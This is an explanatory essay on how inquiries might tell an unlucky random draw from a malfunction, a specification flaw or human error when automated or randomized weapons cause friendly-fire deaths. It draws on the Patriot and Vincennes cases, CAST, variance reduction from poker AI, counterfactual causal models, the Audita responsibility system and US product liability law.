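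The Army had some good reasons for using an automated system like Patriot. A ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to manage every step, and Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. The Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. After the Hornet's loss, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, which Hawley thinks effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm that restriction would have done.

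### Looking for the missing constraint

Investigators who look for a broken part will find one in the Tornado's IFF and may stop there. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) that works even when nothing has broken. STAMP is her model of how accidents happen. In it, each level of an organization is supposed to keep the people and machines below it within limits, called safety constraints. Investigators using CAST ask which constraint was missing or unenforced, and why.

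*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, applies the nine steps of CAST to the Tornado. The investigator names the hazards, states the constraints that should have controlled them, identifies who was responsible for enforcing those constraints, and lists the events. The investigator then examines the physical encounter between the battery and the aircraft, followed by each higher level of command. The last three steps cover communication between the levels, changes that had raised the risk over time, and recommendations.

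McCarthy identifies three hazards: a friendly aircraft was within range, nobody had identified it correctly, and the battery engaged it. The first was unavoidable because the aircraft and the battery both had to operate in the same area. The constraints were therefore to identify friendly aircraft, avoid launching at them, be able to call off a launch, and coordinate air and ground forces.

The method also involves establishing what each person believed at the time. The Patriot crew believed a missile was attacking them and that Mode 4 would identify any friendly aircraft. The Tornado's crew believed their IFF was working. Neither crew had much reason to doubt these beliefs, so McCarthy looks for people higher up who could have corrected them.

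| Level | What went wrong, in McCarthy's analysis |
|---|---|
| Patriot battery | Relied on Mode 4 alone and used criteria meant for missiles worldwide |
| Battalion headquarters | Let the battery operate with one means of identification and never told it to narrow the criteria |
| RAF wing | Checked only Mode 4 before takeoff and didn't check replies in flight |
| Land command | Didn't give the batteries a full picture of friendly aircraft |
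| Air command | Set approach heights and speeds without allowing for the Patriot batteries |
| Combined headquarters | Had inadequate policies for IFF checks, missile criteria and shared airspace |

The radio relay to battalion headquarters was too slow for identifying one aircraft in the middle of an engagement. But headquarters could have used it beforehand to send narrower criteria, which the crew could have typed in by hand. McCarthy also points out that commanders had chosen to let the battery operate without its communications equipment so that it could protect the troops nearby.

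McCarthy relied on the published British and American reports, and parts of the analysis are guesswork. For example, McCarthy suggests that battalion headquarters may have thought IFF would be enough, but doesn't quote anyone who was there. The analysis also stops at the combined headquarters in Qatar, leaving out the officials and engineers who wrote, tested and accepted the broad criteria.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the problem to how Patriot's software was developed. In 1985, Raytheon won a contract to modernize the software, and it left most testing by soldiers until the work was nearly complete. By then it was too late to change the basic design, so operators had to cope with whatever the software did badly.

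CAST needs some adjustment for a randomized weapon. Officials had accepted that the drone would fire above an allied truck at about one alarm in 500, so the constraint they approved was a limit on how often this could happen, rather than a ban. An investigator using CAST would ask who was responsible for enforcing that limit. Someone had to keep counting the trucks after the drone entered service, because more traffic would raise the risk even if the drone stayed the same.

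### Three tests for an approved distribution

To judge whether an approved distribution was any good, investigators can ask:

1. Was each possible action acceptable by itself in that setting?
2. Were the probabilities right?
3. Was the weapon used in the setting for which officials had approved the distribution?

Investigators can judge an action by itself by imagining that an officer with only the drone's information had ordered it directly. If the order would have been wrong, the drone's list of options should not have included the action. A probability distribution that gives a drone a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing over a crowded market is bad even if the drone never does so.

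With the burnt truck, if the drone has no sensor that can see vehicles at night, an officer might reasonably accept the expected 2% chance that a truck is on the road below to stop an armed intruder. The specification for the road would then pass. It would fail if the drone had a camera that could have shown the truck but the specification didn't require the drone to use it.

To judge the probabilities, investigators need to know what the road added to the base's defence. Suppose that in trials, an intruder that kept away from the river got through 20% of the time when the drone waited at the river and 8% of the time when it waited at the road. An intruder that kept away from the road got through 12% of the time when the drone was at the river and 80% of the time when it was at the road. With a 10% chance of choosing the road, the two routes are equally good for the enemy:

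0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 8% = 18.8%

0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 80% = 18.8%

The table shows what to expect over 500 alarms if the enemy knows the probabilities and always picks the better route.

| Chance of choosing the road | Intruders that get through | Interceptions above a truck, if one is there at 1 alarm in 50 | Interceptions above a truck, if one is there at 1 alarm in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
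| 5% | 97 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 94 | 1 | 10 |
| 20% | 128 | 2 | 20 |

Nobody could defend a 20% chance, which lets more intruders through and endangers more trucks than a 10% chance. Compared with never choosing the road, a 10% chance stops six more intruders but means firing above one truck. That is worthwhile if an intruder that gets through does, on average, more than a sixth of the harm of firing above a truck. Officials who had made this comparison could defend the 10%. But the designers could also have chosen 10% from the trial results alone, as the best answer to the enemy, without thinking about trucks. It would then be acceptable for the truck drivers only by luck.

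The last column of the table covers a change in the setting. Suppose officials approved the distribution in spring, when most convoys ran by day. By autumn the army has moved its convoys to the night, when most of the alarms come, and an allied truck is on the road during one alarm in five. Stopping those six extra intruders now means firing above ten trucks. The probabilities are wrong for this setting unless an intruder does more harm than firing above a truck. Intercepting above the road probably also fails when judged by itself, since few officers would order it with a 20% chance of a truck below.

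So the distribution passes all three tests in spring, but by autumn commanders are using it in a setting nobody approved. This was human error in use if the approval stated the traffic level it was based on, because someone at the base should have noticed the change and taken the road off the list. Otherwise the specification was at fault, because the base had no way of knowing that moving the convoys made the drone more dangerous.

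Patriot did worst on the setting, because its automatic mode suited a barrage and the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. There were no probabilities to judge in its case, but the breadth of its criteria involved a similar trade-off. Broader criteria identify more of the real anti-radiation missiles but also mistake more friendly jets for missiles, and McCarthy warns against making the criteria either too narrow or too broad.

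### Judging by what people could have known

After any death, someone can think of a rule that would have prevented it, such as narrower criteria or keeping the drone away from the road. If every missing rule counts as a specification flaw, no harmful draw can be just unlucky. The same objection applies to CAST, because an investigator can always find some constraint that would have prevented the accident.

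Hawley thinks hindsight distorted the Army's inquiry into the Hornet. The inquiry's board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to call off the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the reprimand seems not to have gone ahead.

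The best answer to the objection is to judge a specification by what its approvers knew, or could reasonably have found out, when they approved it. By that standard, the broad criteria were a flaw. In his 2007 report, Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying targets. The Army assumed that operators would make up for this and never tested the assumption. Ding, drawing on the defence analyst Paul Scharre, adds that testers had identified the danger of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had fixed the problem or covered it in the operators' training.

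Ding considers the ghost tracks much harder to foresee, because they arose from an unusual interaction between radars working close together. Blaming the designers for them would be unfair without evidence that someone had seen the effect before. But commanders could have worked out from the system's settings that returning a launcher to "ready" in automatic mode might fire a missile.

In a 1992 paper, Hawley had also warned about the Army's reliance on automation. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. This is weaker evidence than the test results, because the paper applied general research on automation to air defence, and people tend to remember the general warnings that came true and forget the rest.

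The case of the Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, shows why the date of a warning matters. Government auditors had been examining the testing of the ship's Aegis system since September 1987. They found that crews in the tests could often guess the direction, timing and type of the next threat. Their report came out three weeks after the airliner was shot down, but they had finished their interviews in March, before the shootdown. As Ding points out, hindsight therefore had little chance to influence their criticism.

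Ding also interviewed Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s. Jaffe recalled pushing for a display that showed how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, which might have kept the crew from thinking that the airliner was descending. But Jaffe gave this account in 2023, 35 years after the shootdown. He also acknowledged that his managers had some valid objections, including the lack of space on the display and the risk of overloading operators with information. Omitting a feature is harder to call a flaw when engineers considered it and rejected it for good reasons than when nobody thought of it.

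Experts can disagree about whether an event was foreseeable even when it is well understood. A later reconstruction suggests that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing. Anyone who asked about the old number would have heard about a descending aircraft. Some have called this a freak occurrence. Ding argues that the danger of reassigning track numbers was well known, and that the system should at least have alerted the operators.

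Investigators of a randomized weapon will have the same difficulty, because they too judge what was foreseeable after learning what happened. They could reduce the bias by giving the approval file to reviewers who haven't heard about the accident, mixed in with files for similar weapons that have harmed nobody. If the reviewers reject the distribution from the burnt-truck case no more often than the others, the case for a specification flaw is weak. This would work only if officials had written down their assumptions, test results and unresolved objections at the time of approval. It would also be difficult to do for a famous accident or a very secret weapon.

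Judging a specification by what was knowable at approval doesn't excuse people who keep using it after they learn more. The officials who approved the drone in spring could not have known about the autumn convoys, but anyone who renewed the approval in autumn should have checked the traffic. The Army had a similar chance to reconsider when it tested new Patriot software after the 2003 shootdowns. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that the test still produced far too many mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and far too many of the conditions that lead to them. Those who requested the software's release nevertheless mostly ignored the human performance problems and inadequate training that the test had exposed.

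## Measuring how much was luck and how much was design

An inquiry may find that the drone drew its action fairly but that officials should have approved a safer distribution. Insurers, lawyers and families will then want to know how much luck and design each contributed to the deaths. Investigators can subtract the luck by comparing the result of the action the weapon drew with the average result of all the actions it could have drawn. They can instead keep the luck the same, change the design, and work out whether the harm would still have happened. These methods measure different things and can give very different figures for the same accident. Research on them has used card games, simulated hospitals and simulated factories, not weapons.

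### Subtracting the luck of the draw

Suppose an armed drone flies to its target by route A 70% of the time and by route B 30% of the time. Route A crosses farmland, where the drone has a 1% risk of harming a bystander. Route B passes a village, where the risk is 5%. The risk of the policy as a whole is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%

One day the drone draws B and harms a villager. Drawing B raised the risk from 2.2% to 5%, so the draw added 2.8 percentage points of bad luck. Drawing A would have lowered the risk to 1%, 1.2 points of good luck. The 2.2% comes from the design, because officials accepted that risk before the drone drew anything, and whether they should have is a question about the specification.

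The same calculation works for any number of actions. Let *p*(*a*) be the approved probability of action *a*, and let *u*(*a*) be the estimated risk of taking it. If the drone draws *a*,

luck of the draw = *u*(*a*) − [*p*(1)*u*(1) + *p*(2)*u*(2) + …]

The sum in brackets is the average risk over all the actions the drone could have drawn. Over many draws, *u*(*a*) averages to the same sum, so the luck averages to zero. For the two routes, 0.3 × 2.8 − 0.7 × 1.2 = 0. This holds even if the risk estimates are badly wrong, as long as the probabilities are right and nobody changes the estimates after seeing the draw. Correcting for luck makes a weapon's record less noisy and is unbiased, meaning that it doesn't, on average, make the weapon look safer or more dangerous.

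The draw accounts for little of this accident. It raised the risk to 5%, and the other 95 percentage points came from whatever happened on route B that day, such as a villager walking under the flight path.

### Ten times fewer poker hands

Poker researchers developed this kind of correction because luck made it hard to measure their programs' skill. In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals. It lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was barely statistically significant. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that subtracts the luck of every card and of every random choice by a player whose probabilities are known. It also averages over the other cards that player could have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way.

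In their tests on no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the results by about 68%. The number of hands needed for a firm conclusion is proportional to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT cut the number of hands needed roughly tenfold. More recent papers report larger reductions in variance. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports a thirtyfold reduction on a current benchmark, and *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports a median of 54-fold across 15 set-ups in which language models played poker.

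For the two-route drone, subtracting the effect of the draw would reduce the number of flights investigators need by only about 1.6%. Each flight either harms someone or doesn't, so the variance of the outcome is 0.022 × 0.978, or about 0.0215. The draw accounts for 0.7 × 0.012² + 0.3 × 0.028², or about 0.00034, which is 1.6% of the total. Poker researchers get a much larger reduction because they can also correct for the cards, using the known probabilities of a shuffled deck. Investigators can't correct for where villagers happen to be in the same way, because nobody knows the exact chance that one will be under the flight path.

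Investigators could use a guess, but the method might then just return that guess. For the burnt truck, officials assumed that an allied truck would be on the road at one alarm in fifty. If investigators use that figure to correct for the random draw and the truck's presence, they get a corrected risk of exactly 0.2% for every alarm, whether or not anyone died. They would still get 0.2% if trucks were really there at one alarm in five, which would make the true risk 2%.

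### Choosing the estimates after the accident

Investigators must also set the risk estimates before they see the record. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, showed why by taking 10,000 hands from an experiment with the poker program Pluribus and tuning the value estimates afterwards. With one set of estimates, every player appeared to have won by more than twenty times what poker players consider an immense margin, which is impossible because one player's winnings come from the others. With other sets, they could "prove" either that a given player had won or that the same player had lost, both with overwhelming statistical significance.

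A manufacturer could do the same with simple arithmetic. Suppose the two-route drone makes 100 flights, takes route B 40 times instead of the expected 30, and causes four harms. Each of the ten extra trips carried 4 percentage points more risk than a trip by route A, so bad luck explains 0.4 of a harm and the corrected rate is 3.6%. The manufacturer then notices that B came up too often and argues that B's real risk was 20%. On that figure, each extra trip added 19 points of risk, bad luck explains 1.9 harms, and the corrected rate falls to 2.1%, just under the approved 2.2%. This works only if nobody recalculates the risk of the policy, which would be 6.7% if B were that dangerous.

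Li and colleagues explain that evaluators have to decide whether to correct for a random draw before they see its result. A military that corrected for bad luck after every accident, but never for good luck after uneventful flights, would make any weapon look safer than it is.

Kim and Sandholm also cut the number of hands needed by up to 43% by giving less weight to results that depend on uncertain value estimates. They warn that this may introduce bias. For a weapon, the smaller sample would not justify that risk, because the estimates are likely to be most uncertain in unusual situations, such as a night convoy, where harm may also be most likely.

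The correction is still useful. Pluribus lost money in its experiment, but AIVAT showed that it had played better than its human opponents. A military might similarly be right that a drone with a bad record had only been unlucky. Outsiders would have good reason to believe this if the approval file contained the estimates, dated before the first flight.

### Keeping the luck and changing the design

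The villager's family will probably care less about percentage points than about whether she would have been unharmed if the drone had taken route A. This is a counterfactual question, a question about what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else the same.

A structural causal model is the usual mathematical tool for such questions. It treats each event as a fixed function of its causes and some noise, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe how to use one. The investigator works out which values of the noise fit what happened, changes one thing in the model, and reruns it with the same noise.

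For the weapon's own draw, the noise is the recorded random number. The drone over the burnt truck drew 0.94, and its software assigned numbers from 0.9 upwards to the road. If officials had approved a 5% chance of the road instead of 10%, the programmers could have raised the boundary to 0.95, and the same draw would have sent the drone to the river. But they could also have assigned the road the numbers from 0.90 to 0.95, and the drone would still have flown to the road. Both programs choose the road 5% of the time, and nobody wrote either of them, so investigators can't check which one the drone would have used. They can say that a 5% chance would have halved the risk, but they can't determine from the recorded number whether it would have saved these two soldiers.

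The surroundings are harder still, because nobody recorded their noise. Three models of the two-route drone all reproduce its known risks:

| How harm arises | Chance of harm on A, given harm on B |
|---|---|
| Anything that causes harm on A would also cause harm on B, such as a camera fault | 20% |
| The causes on the two routes are unrelated | 1% |
| The causes never occur together, as when one group of people walks along either A or B | 0% |

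In the first model, the 1% of occasions with harm on A all fall within the 5% with harm on B, so one in five of the occasions with harm on B would also have had harm on A. More flights can't show which model is right, because the drone can't fly both routes at the same moment. With more than two outcomes, the choice of model can matter even more. Oberst and Sontag give an example where swapping two of the four outcomes in the list changes the counterfactual from the third outcome with certainty to the fourth with certainty.

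### The Gumbel-max method

Oberst and Sontag suggest choosing among such models with a rule they call counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome *i* happened, and a change in the action would multiply its probability by some factor. The rule allows the outcome to switch to *j* only if the change multiplies the probability of *j* by a larger factor. So if the change makes *i* more likely and every other outcome less likely, *i* would still have happened.

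Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this rule. For each possible outcome, it takes the logarithm of the probability and adds a random amount, −log(−log *v*), where *v* is a random number between 0 and 1. The outcome with the highest total happens, which gives each outcome its correct probability. To answer a counterfactual, the investigator keeps random amounts that fit what happened, puts in the new probabilities, and sees which total is now highest.

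The language models in Karvonen and colleagues' tests picked their words by a rule of this kind, so it would describe the actual software, but for a village it is an assumption that no data can test. For the two-route drone, Gumbel-max gives a 20% chance of harm on route A, the highest figure any of the models allows. It therefore favors anyone arguing that the draw made little difference.

A model that leaves out an important variable can also give a wrong answer with high confidence. Oberst and Sontag tested their model on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hid from it the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. The model rated a computer-learned treatment policy above the simulated doctors' policy, although the new policy was in fact worse. In about 10% of the cases, it predicted that a patient who had died would most likely have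 lived under the new policy. One patient's full chart showed that this was wrong, because the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag meant the method to pick out cases for experts to review, which is also the safest way to use it after an accident.

### Ranges instead of single answers

Investigators can report a range of answers instead of choosing one model. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) defines the best possible range as the smallest and largest answers among all models that match the data and the stated assumptions. For the two-route drone, the chance of harm on route A is between 0% and 20%, so route A would have had at least an 80% chance of avoiding the harm.

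The manufacturer could truthfully say that drawing B added only 2.8 points of risk, while the family's lawyer could truthfully say that a different draw would very probably have spared her. An inquiry that published only one of these figures would mislead people.

The range isn't always so helpful. If route A had a 4% risk, the probability that it would have avoided the harm could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Without further evidence, investigators can be sure that the other route would more likely than not have prevented the harm only if the drawn route was more than twice as risky.

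*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) shows that partial knowledge of the causes can narrow the range. For instance, if harm on route A could happen only by day and the villager's accident happened at night, taking route A would certainly have avoided it.

Ranges grow quickly over a long series of decisions. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) derives formulas for calculating them quickly even for a long series. In one toy example, the data alone allowed any probability from 0% to 100% for each of two outcomes. Gumbel-max gave 35% and 65%. The paper instead combined counterfactual stability with two further rules: what happened can't become less likely in the counterfactual, and what could have happened but didn't can't become more likely. This gave exactly 40% and 60%. Both sets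 of assumptions sound reasonable, but they contradict each other, and the data can't be used to choose between them.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) also allow for limited data in a later paper, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. They estimated the score a different policy would have earned in a simple simulated maze, where the true value was 333. The average range was 183 to 398 with 10,000 recorded runs and 241 to 389 with a million. Even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities, it was still 249 to 387. More test flights would likewise reduce only part of the uncertainty about a weapon.

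The same method can find the fewest changes to a series of decisions that would have achieved a chosen average score, even under the least favorable model. In one failed run through the maze, one change kept most of the simulated alternatives out of a fire, but most reached the goal only with two changes. Gumbel-max often found too few changes, so an inquiry that relied on it might recommend an inadequate fix.

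### When the enemy would have done something else

Changing one action may change how other people respond. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, imagine a bodyguard who can put an antidote in either a victim's water or the victim's wine. An assassin sees the bodyguard choose the water, poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's widely used definition of causation, the bodyguard's choice is a cause, because an antidote in the wine would have neutralized the poison. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water. Under the definition Triantafyllou and colleagues propose, only the poisoning is a cause. Counting the bodyguard's choice as a cause requires changing it while holding the assassin's choice fixed. Their definition rules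 this out, because changing the assassin's choice alone would have saved the victim.

The defender who guards a fuel depot three times in four has a similar problem. Suppose the depot burns while the interceptor is on the other road. If the attacker couldn't see where the interceptor was, investigators can assume that the attacker would still have come under a different draw, and that the interceptor would have saved the depot. They can't assume that the attacker would still have come under a different design. If officials had ordered the interceptor to guard the depot every time, an attacker who had worked this out would have gone to the storehouse instead. The depot wouldn't have burnt, but the order would still have been a mistake, because the defender would have lost 1 unit in every attack instead of 0.75 on average.

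Researchers measure a cause's degree of responsibility by counting how many changes it would take to prevent the outcome. If two people each gave an order that was enough to cause the harm, both orders would have to change to prevent it, so each person has a degree of 1/2. If changing one person's action alone would have prevented the harm, that person has a degree of 1. Several people can have a degree of 1 for the same harm, so these figures are not shares of the blame.

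The result depends heavily on the definition of a cause. When Triantafyllou and colleagues corrected two faults they saw in the older definitions, the total change in the players' degrees of responsibility in a simulated card game reached 50% to 112%, depending on the method. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, found a faster way to approximate these degrees. But they also found that even unlimited computing may not give a good answer if the records contain too little information about the noise.

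Investigators can also ask how a different action would have helped. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a case in which a clinician followed an AI system's advice and the patient died. They estimated that overriding the advice at one step would have given an 82% chance of successful treatment. About 46% of this benefit would have come from what the clinician and the AI system did afterwards, and the rest from the patient's changed condition. For a weapon, a similar calculation could show whether an officer's override would have worked by itself or only because others would have reacted well to it. This calculation also relies on an assumption about the noise that data can't check.

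### Audita

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines degrees of responsibility with records that are hard to forge. It is meant for groups of machines commanded by AI models, for example in a factory. Each participant signs its messages with a secret digital key and lists the earlier messages it is acting on. The system seals the messages into a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

After an accident, Audita discards commands whose effects never reached the harm. It then replays the incident with a command removed, or with a missing command added, and checks whether the harm still happens. It reports each participant's degree of responsibility separately from whether that participant broke a rule.

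Suppose, in the burnt truck case, that a server sent the drone to the road and the duty officer forgot to block fire there. A different draw would have saved the soldiers, and so would the block, so the server and the officer each have a degree of 1. The officer broke a rule. If the server drew fairly from the approved distribution, it was a cause of the deaths but broke no rule, which describes an unlucky draw well. But if the distribution was reckless, nobody would be at fault under the system unless its rules made someone responsible for checking the probabilities. When Du and Chen changed the rules but not the causal facts, the finding of fault changed in about 70% of cases.

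The first test of Audita used language models that solved mathematics problems as a team. The error in its degrees of responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. Audita made no errors on a set of simulated robot accidents based on 42 real ones. The correct answers came from the same kind of replay that Audita uses, so the result shows that the program works as intended, but not that its definition of responsibility is right.

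A test on 300 simulated accidents that nobody had caused is more useful for understanding unlucky draws. Audita identified no culprit in any of them, while the language models named one every time, even though they could have answered "none".

### What would work for a weapon

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions, all of which would be hard to meet for a weapon in combat. One is that investigators can rerun every component exactly. They may be able to rerun the drone's software, but not the truck, the wind or the intruder. When Du and Chen tried a reduced version of Audita on 184 logs that nobody could rerun, it identified the right participant 41% of the time, no better than language models that only read the logs.

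Another assumption is that participants influence each other only through recorded messages. But an enemy doesn't use the drone's message system, and neither does an officer who shouts across a room. In a test where participants moved 31% of their coordination off the record, Audita did not detect part of their responsibility, but it never assigned anyone too much.

The remaining assumption is that nobody steals a key. Enemies capture drones, and an enemy who extracted a drone's key could sign false messages in its name. Even without stealing a key, a participant can make an innocent participant a genuine cause of an incident. Du and Chen simulated 600 such incidents, and each time Audita identified the participant that had framed the innocent one and did not find the innocent one at fault. An enemy can similarly frame a drone that has no defect by sending an intruder just as a truck passes,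 but this enemy signs no messages that could expose the plan.

An adapting enemy affects the luck calculation less. Luck averages out to zero however the enemy behaves, as long as the enemy can't predict the draw. But the 2.2% is an average over past behavior and goes out of date once the enemy changes tactics. Investigators should therefore use the risk estimates that were current on the day of the incident, provided someone recorded them beforehand.

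Investigators can usually give at most a range for everything outside the software. The soldiers in the truck would almost certainly have lived if the drone had gone to the river, but the intruder might then have reached the base. In trials with 100 intruders that kept away from the river, 20 got past a drone waiting at the river and 8 got past a drone waiting at the road. The road drone therefore stopped 92, of which between 12 and 20 would have got past the river drone. If this intruder behaved like the ones in the trials, the chance that it would have got through is between 13% and 22%. A replay cannot show what it would then have hit.

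## How the finding moves blame between designers, testers and commanders

The two soldiers' families may be able to sue the drone's manufacturer if the inquiry into the burnt truck finds a coding error, but they may have nobody to sue if it finds an unlucky draw. Responsibility would then lie mainly with the officials who approved a one-in-ten chance of firing above the road, and the US government is largely immune from suits over combat. No court is known to have ruled on a deliberately randomized weapon, so lawyers would have to argue from cases about helicopters, missiles and air-defence systems that don't choose at random.

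### Who answers for what

| Finding | Who has most to answer for | What could shift the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | The officials who approved the distribution and the commander who used the weapon | The company knew of a danger and didn't tell the officials |
| Malfunction, failed part | The manufacturer, or the crew that maintained the drone | The part had outlived its stated service life |
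| Malfunction, coding error | The manufacturer | Testers skipped a cheap test that would have found it, or officials fielded the drone knowing about it |
| Specification flaw | Whoever wrote the requirement and the officials who accepted it | The company drafted the requirement itself |
| Interference | The enemy | The designers or the commander left the drone open to a known trick |
| Human error in use | The operator or the commander | The display was confusing or the training poor |
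| Undetermined | Nobody in particular | The rules on who has to prove what |

Enemy interference doesn't always clear the weapon's own side of blame. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a book chapter on criminal law, suggests that a programmer's responsibility for a hacked or spoofed weapon depends on whether the attack was foreseeable and whether safeguards could have stopped it. Spoofing near a front line is highly foreseeable. If the designers let the drone keep firing when its satellite and inertial positions disagreed by 600 meters, the spoofing doesn't excuse the design, even though it led to the deaths.

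Blame doesn't always match the evidence, either. The same chapter describes a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a Volvo testing Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian. The NTSB found failings by both the safety driver and Uber, but prosecutors dropped their criminal investigation of the company and charged the driver. The chapter treats this as typical of a tendency to blame the user of an autonomous system before the people who built it.

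### What the law counts as a defect

American product liability law varies by state, but many courts follow a summary by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the 1998 version, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took every possible care. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and not using it made the product not reasonably safe. Inadequate instructions or warnings can also make a product defective.

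A failed memory chip is a manufacturing defect, so the families wouldn't have to show that anyone had been careless. For a specification flaw, they would have to propose a better design. They might propose a 5% chance of choosing the road, which would have halved the expected number of interceptions above trucks but let through three more intruders in 500 alarms. Or they might argue that the drone should have looked for vehicles at night. If the manual left out that the 10% figure assumed daytime convoys, they could also call the instructions inadequate.

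A coding error is harder to classify because the program departs from what its designers wanted, but does so in every unit. *Harduvel v. General Dynamics* (1989) concerned an F-16 crash that the pilot's widow blamed on chafed wiring. A federal appeals court asked whether the aircraft had been built in a configuration nobody intended, or built as intended but with unwanted results. It treated the wiring as a matter of design. A drone maker could likewise say that it shipped the program it intended to ship. The families would answer that nobody intended a selector that returns "road" whenever two alarms arrive within a second of each other.

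Under the same summary, the families sometimes don't need to identify the defect. A jury may infer one if the harm is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes don't fully explain it. For example, if a new car's brakes fail on its first drive, nobody has to find the faulty part. This inference is much harder with a randomized weapon, because a drone with no defect also fires above an allied truck in about one alarm in 500. The manufacturer can therefore argue that its product sometimes causes this harm even when it works properly.

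The families' case could depend on whether the drone recorded its random number. If it drew 0.41 and flew to the road, the families can prove that it departed from its specification without knowing whether a chip or a line of code was responsible. Without the number, they have to rely on statistics from other drones. This gives manufacturers an incentive to leave the number out of the log. Courts can penalize a company for destroying evidence, but generally not for building a product that never recorded it.

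### Does an approved draw protect the company?

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court gave military suppliers a defence against suits over their designs. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a training crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. But the government's contract required one that opened outward. *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) restates the test. A company is protected if officials approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the company warned the government of the dangers involved. *Boyle* required a warning only about dangers that the company knew about and the government didn't.

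The drone's maker would say that an unlucky draw fits this defence perfectly, because officials approved a 10% chance that the drone would choose the road, the drone chose it with that probability, and two soldiers died as a result of a risk the government had accepted.

The argument works best if officials approved the number, because "90% river, 10% road on an ordinary night" is a precise specification. But the contract might have asked only for a drone whose choices an enemy couldn't predict, leaving the company to pick the probabilities. That is closer to an example the Court gave in *Boyle*, in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it. The maker can deliver the cooling and also include a safety feature that state law requires, so it has no defence if it leaves the feature out. If an official signed a thick file with the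 probabilities somewhere inside, the case falls between these two. Lower courts have generally wanted evidence that officials considered the disputed feature and didn't just rubber-stamp it.

Conformity is harder to prove for a random choice than for a hatch. Anyone can see which way a hatch opens, but a single trip to the road is consistent with a 10% chance, a 60% chance or a jammed selector. To prove conformity, the company would need the random number and evidence that the seeds were sound. Courts generally make the company prove this defence, so a missing record weakens the company's position. However, the company needs the defence only if the families have first made a case, and the missing record may have prevented them from doing so.

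The duty to warn has a gap. If the company's own trials had shown that the camera missed trucks at night and it had kept quiet, the government's approval wouldn't protect it, but a company that never ran night trials has nothing to disclose.

The contractor's defence also depends on what the families sue over. In *Hencely*, the Court stressed that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do "the very thing" that the suit challenges. The government did direct the drone to choose the road one time in ten. But if it said nothing about checking for vehicles, a suit over the missing check challenges the company's choice, not the government's. A competent lawyer would therefore sue over something the approval didn't mention, where it is a much weaker defence than it is for the probabilities.

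### When the harm happens in combat

For years, some courts protected weapon makers in wartime regardless of what an inquiry had found. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), families of people killed when the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims, as Letts (1993) recounts in *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co*. The government is immune from claims over "combatant activities" in wartime, and the court thought the reasons for this immunity also covered the manufacturers. Liability is meant to make people careful, punish them and compensate victims. The court believed that Congress didn't want the military to be too cautious in battle or punished for its mistakes there. It also saw little sense in compensating a few victims of negligence when war deliberately harms so many others.

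Letts, a federal trial judge, took this further. A Maverick missile fired by an American aircraft had killed six Marines near the border of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia in January 1991, and their families alleged that this particular missile was badly made. *Boyle* dealt with designs, so they hoped it would not cover a manufacturing defect. Letts dismissed the case, partly on the grounds that even a suit over bad workmanship would reveal secrets of the missile's design, and that in war delivering weapons quickly matters more than making them free of defects. On this view, the families would have lost even if investigators had proved that the missile had a bad part.

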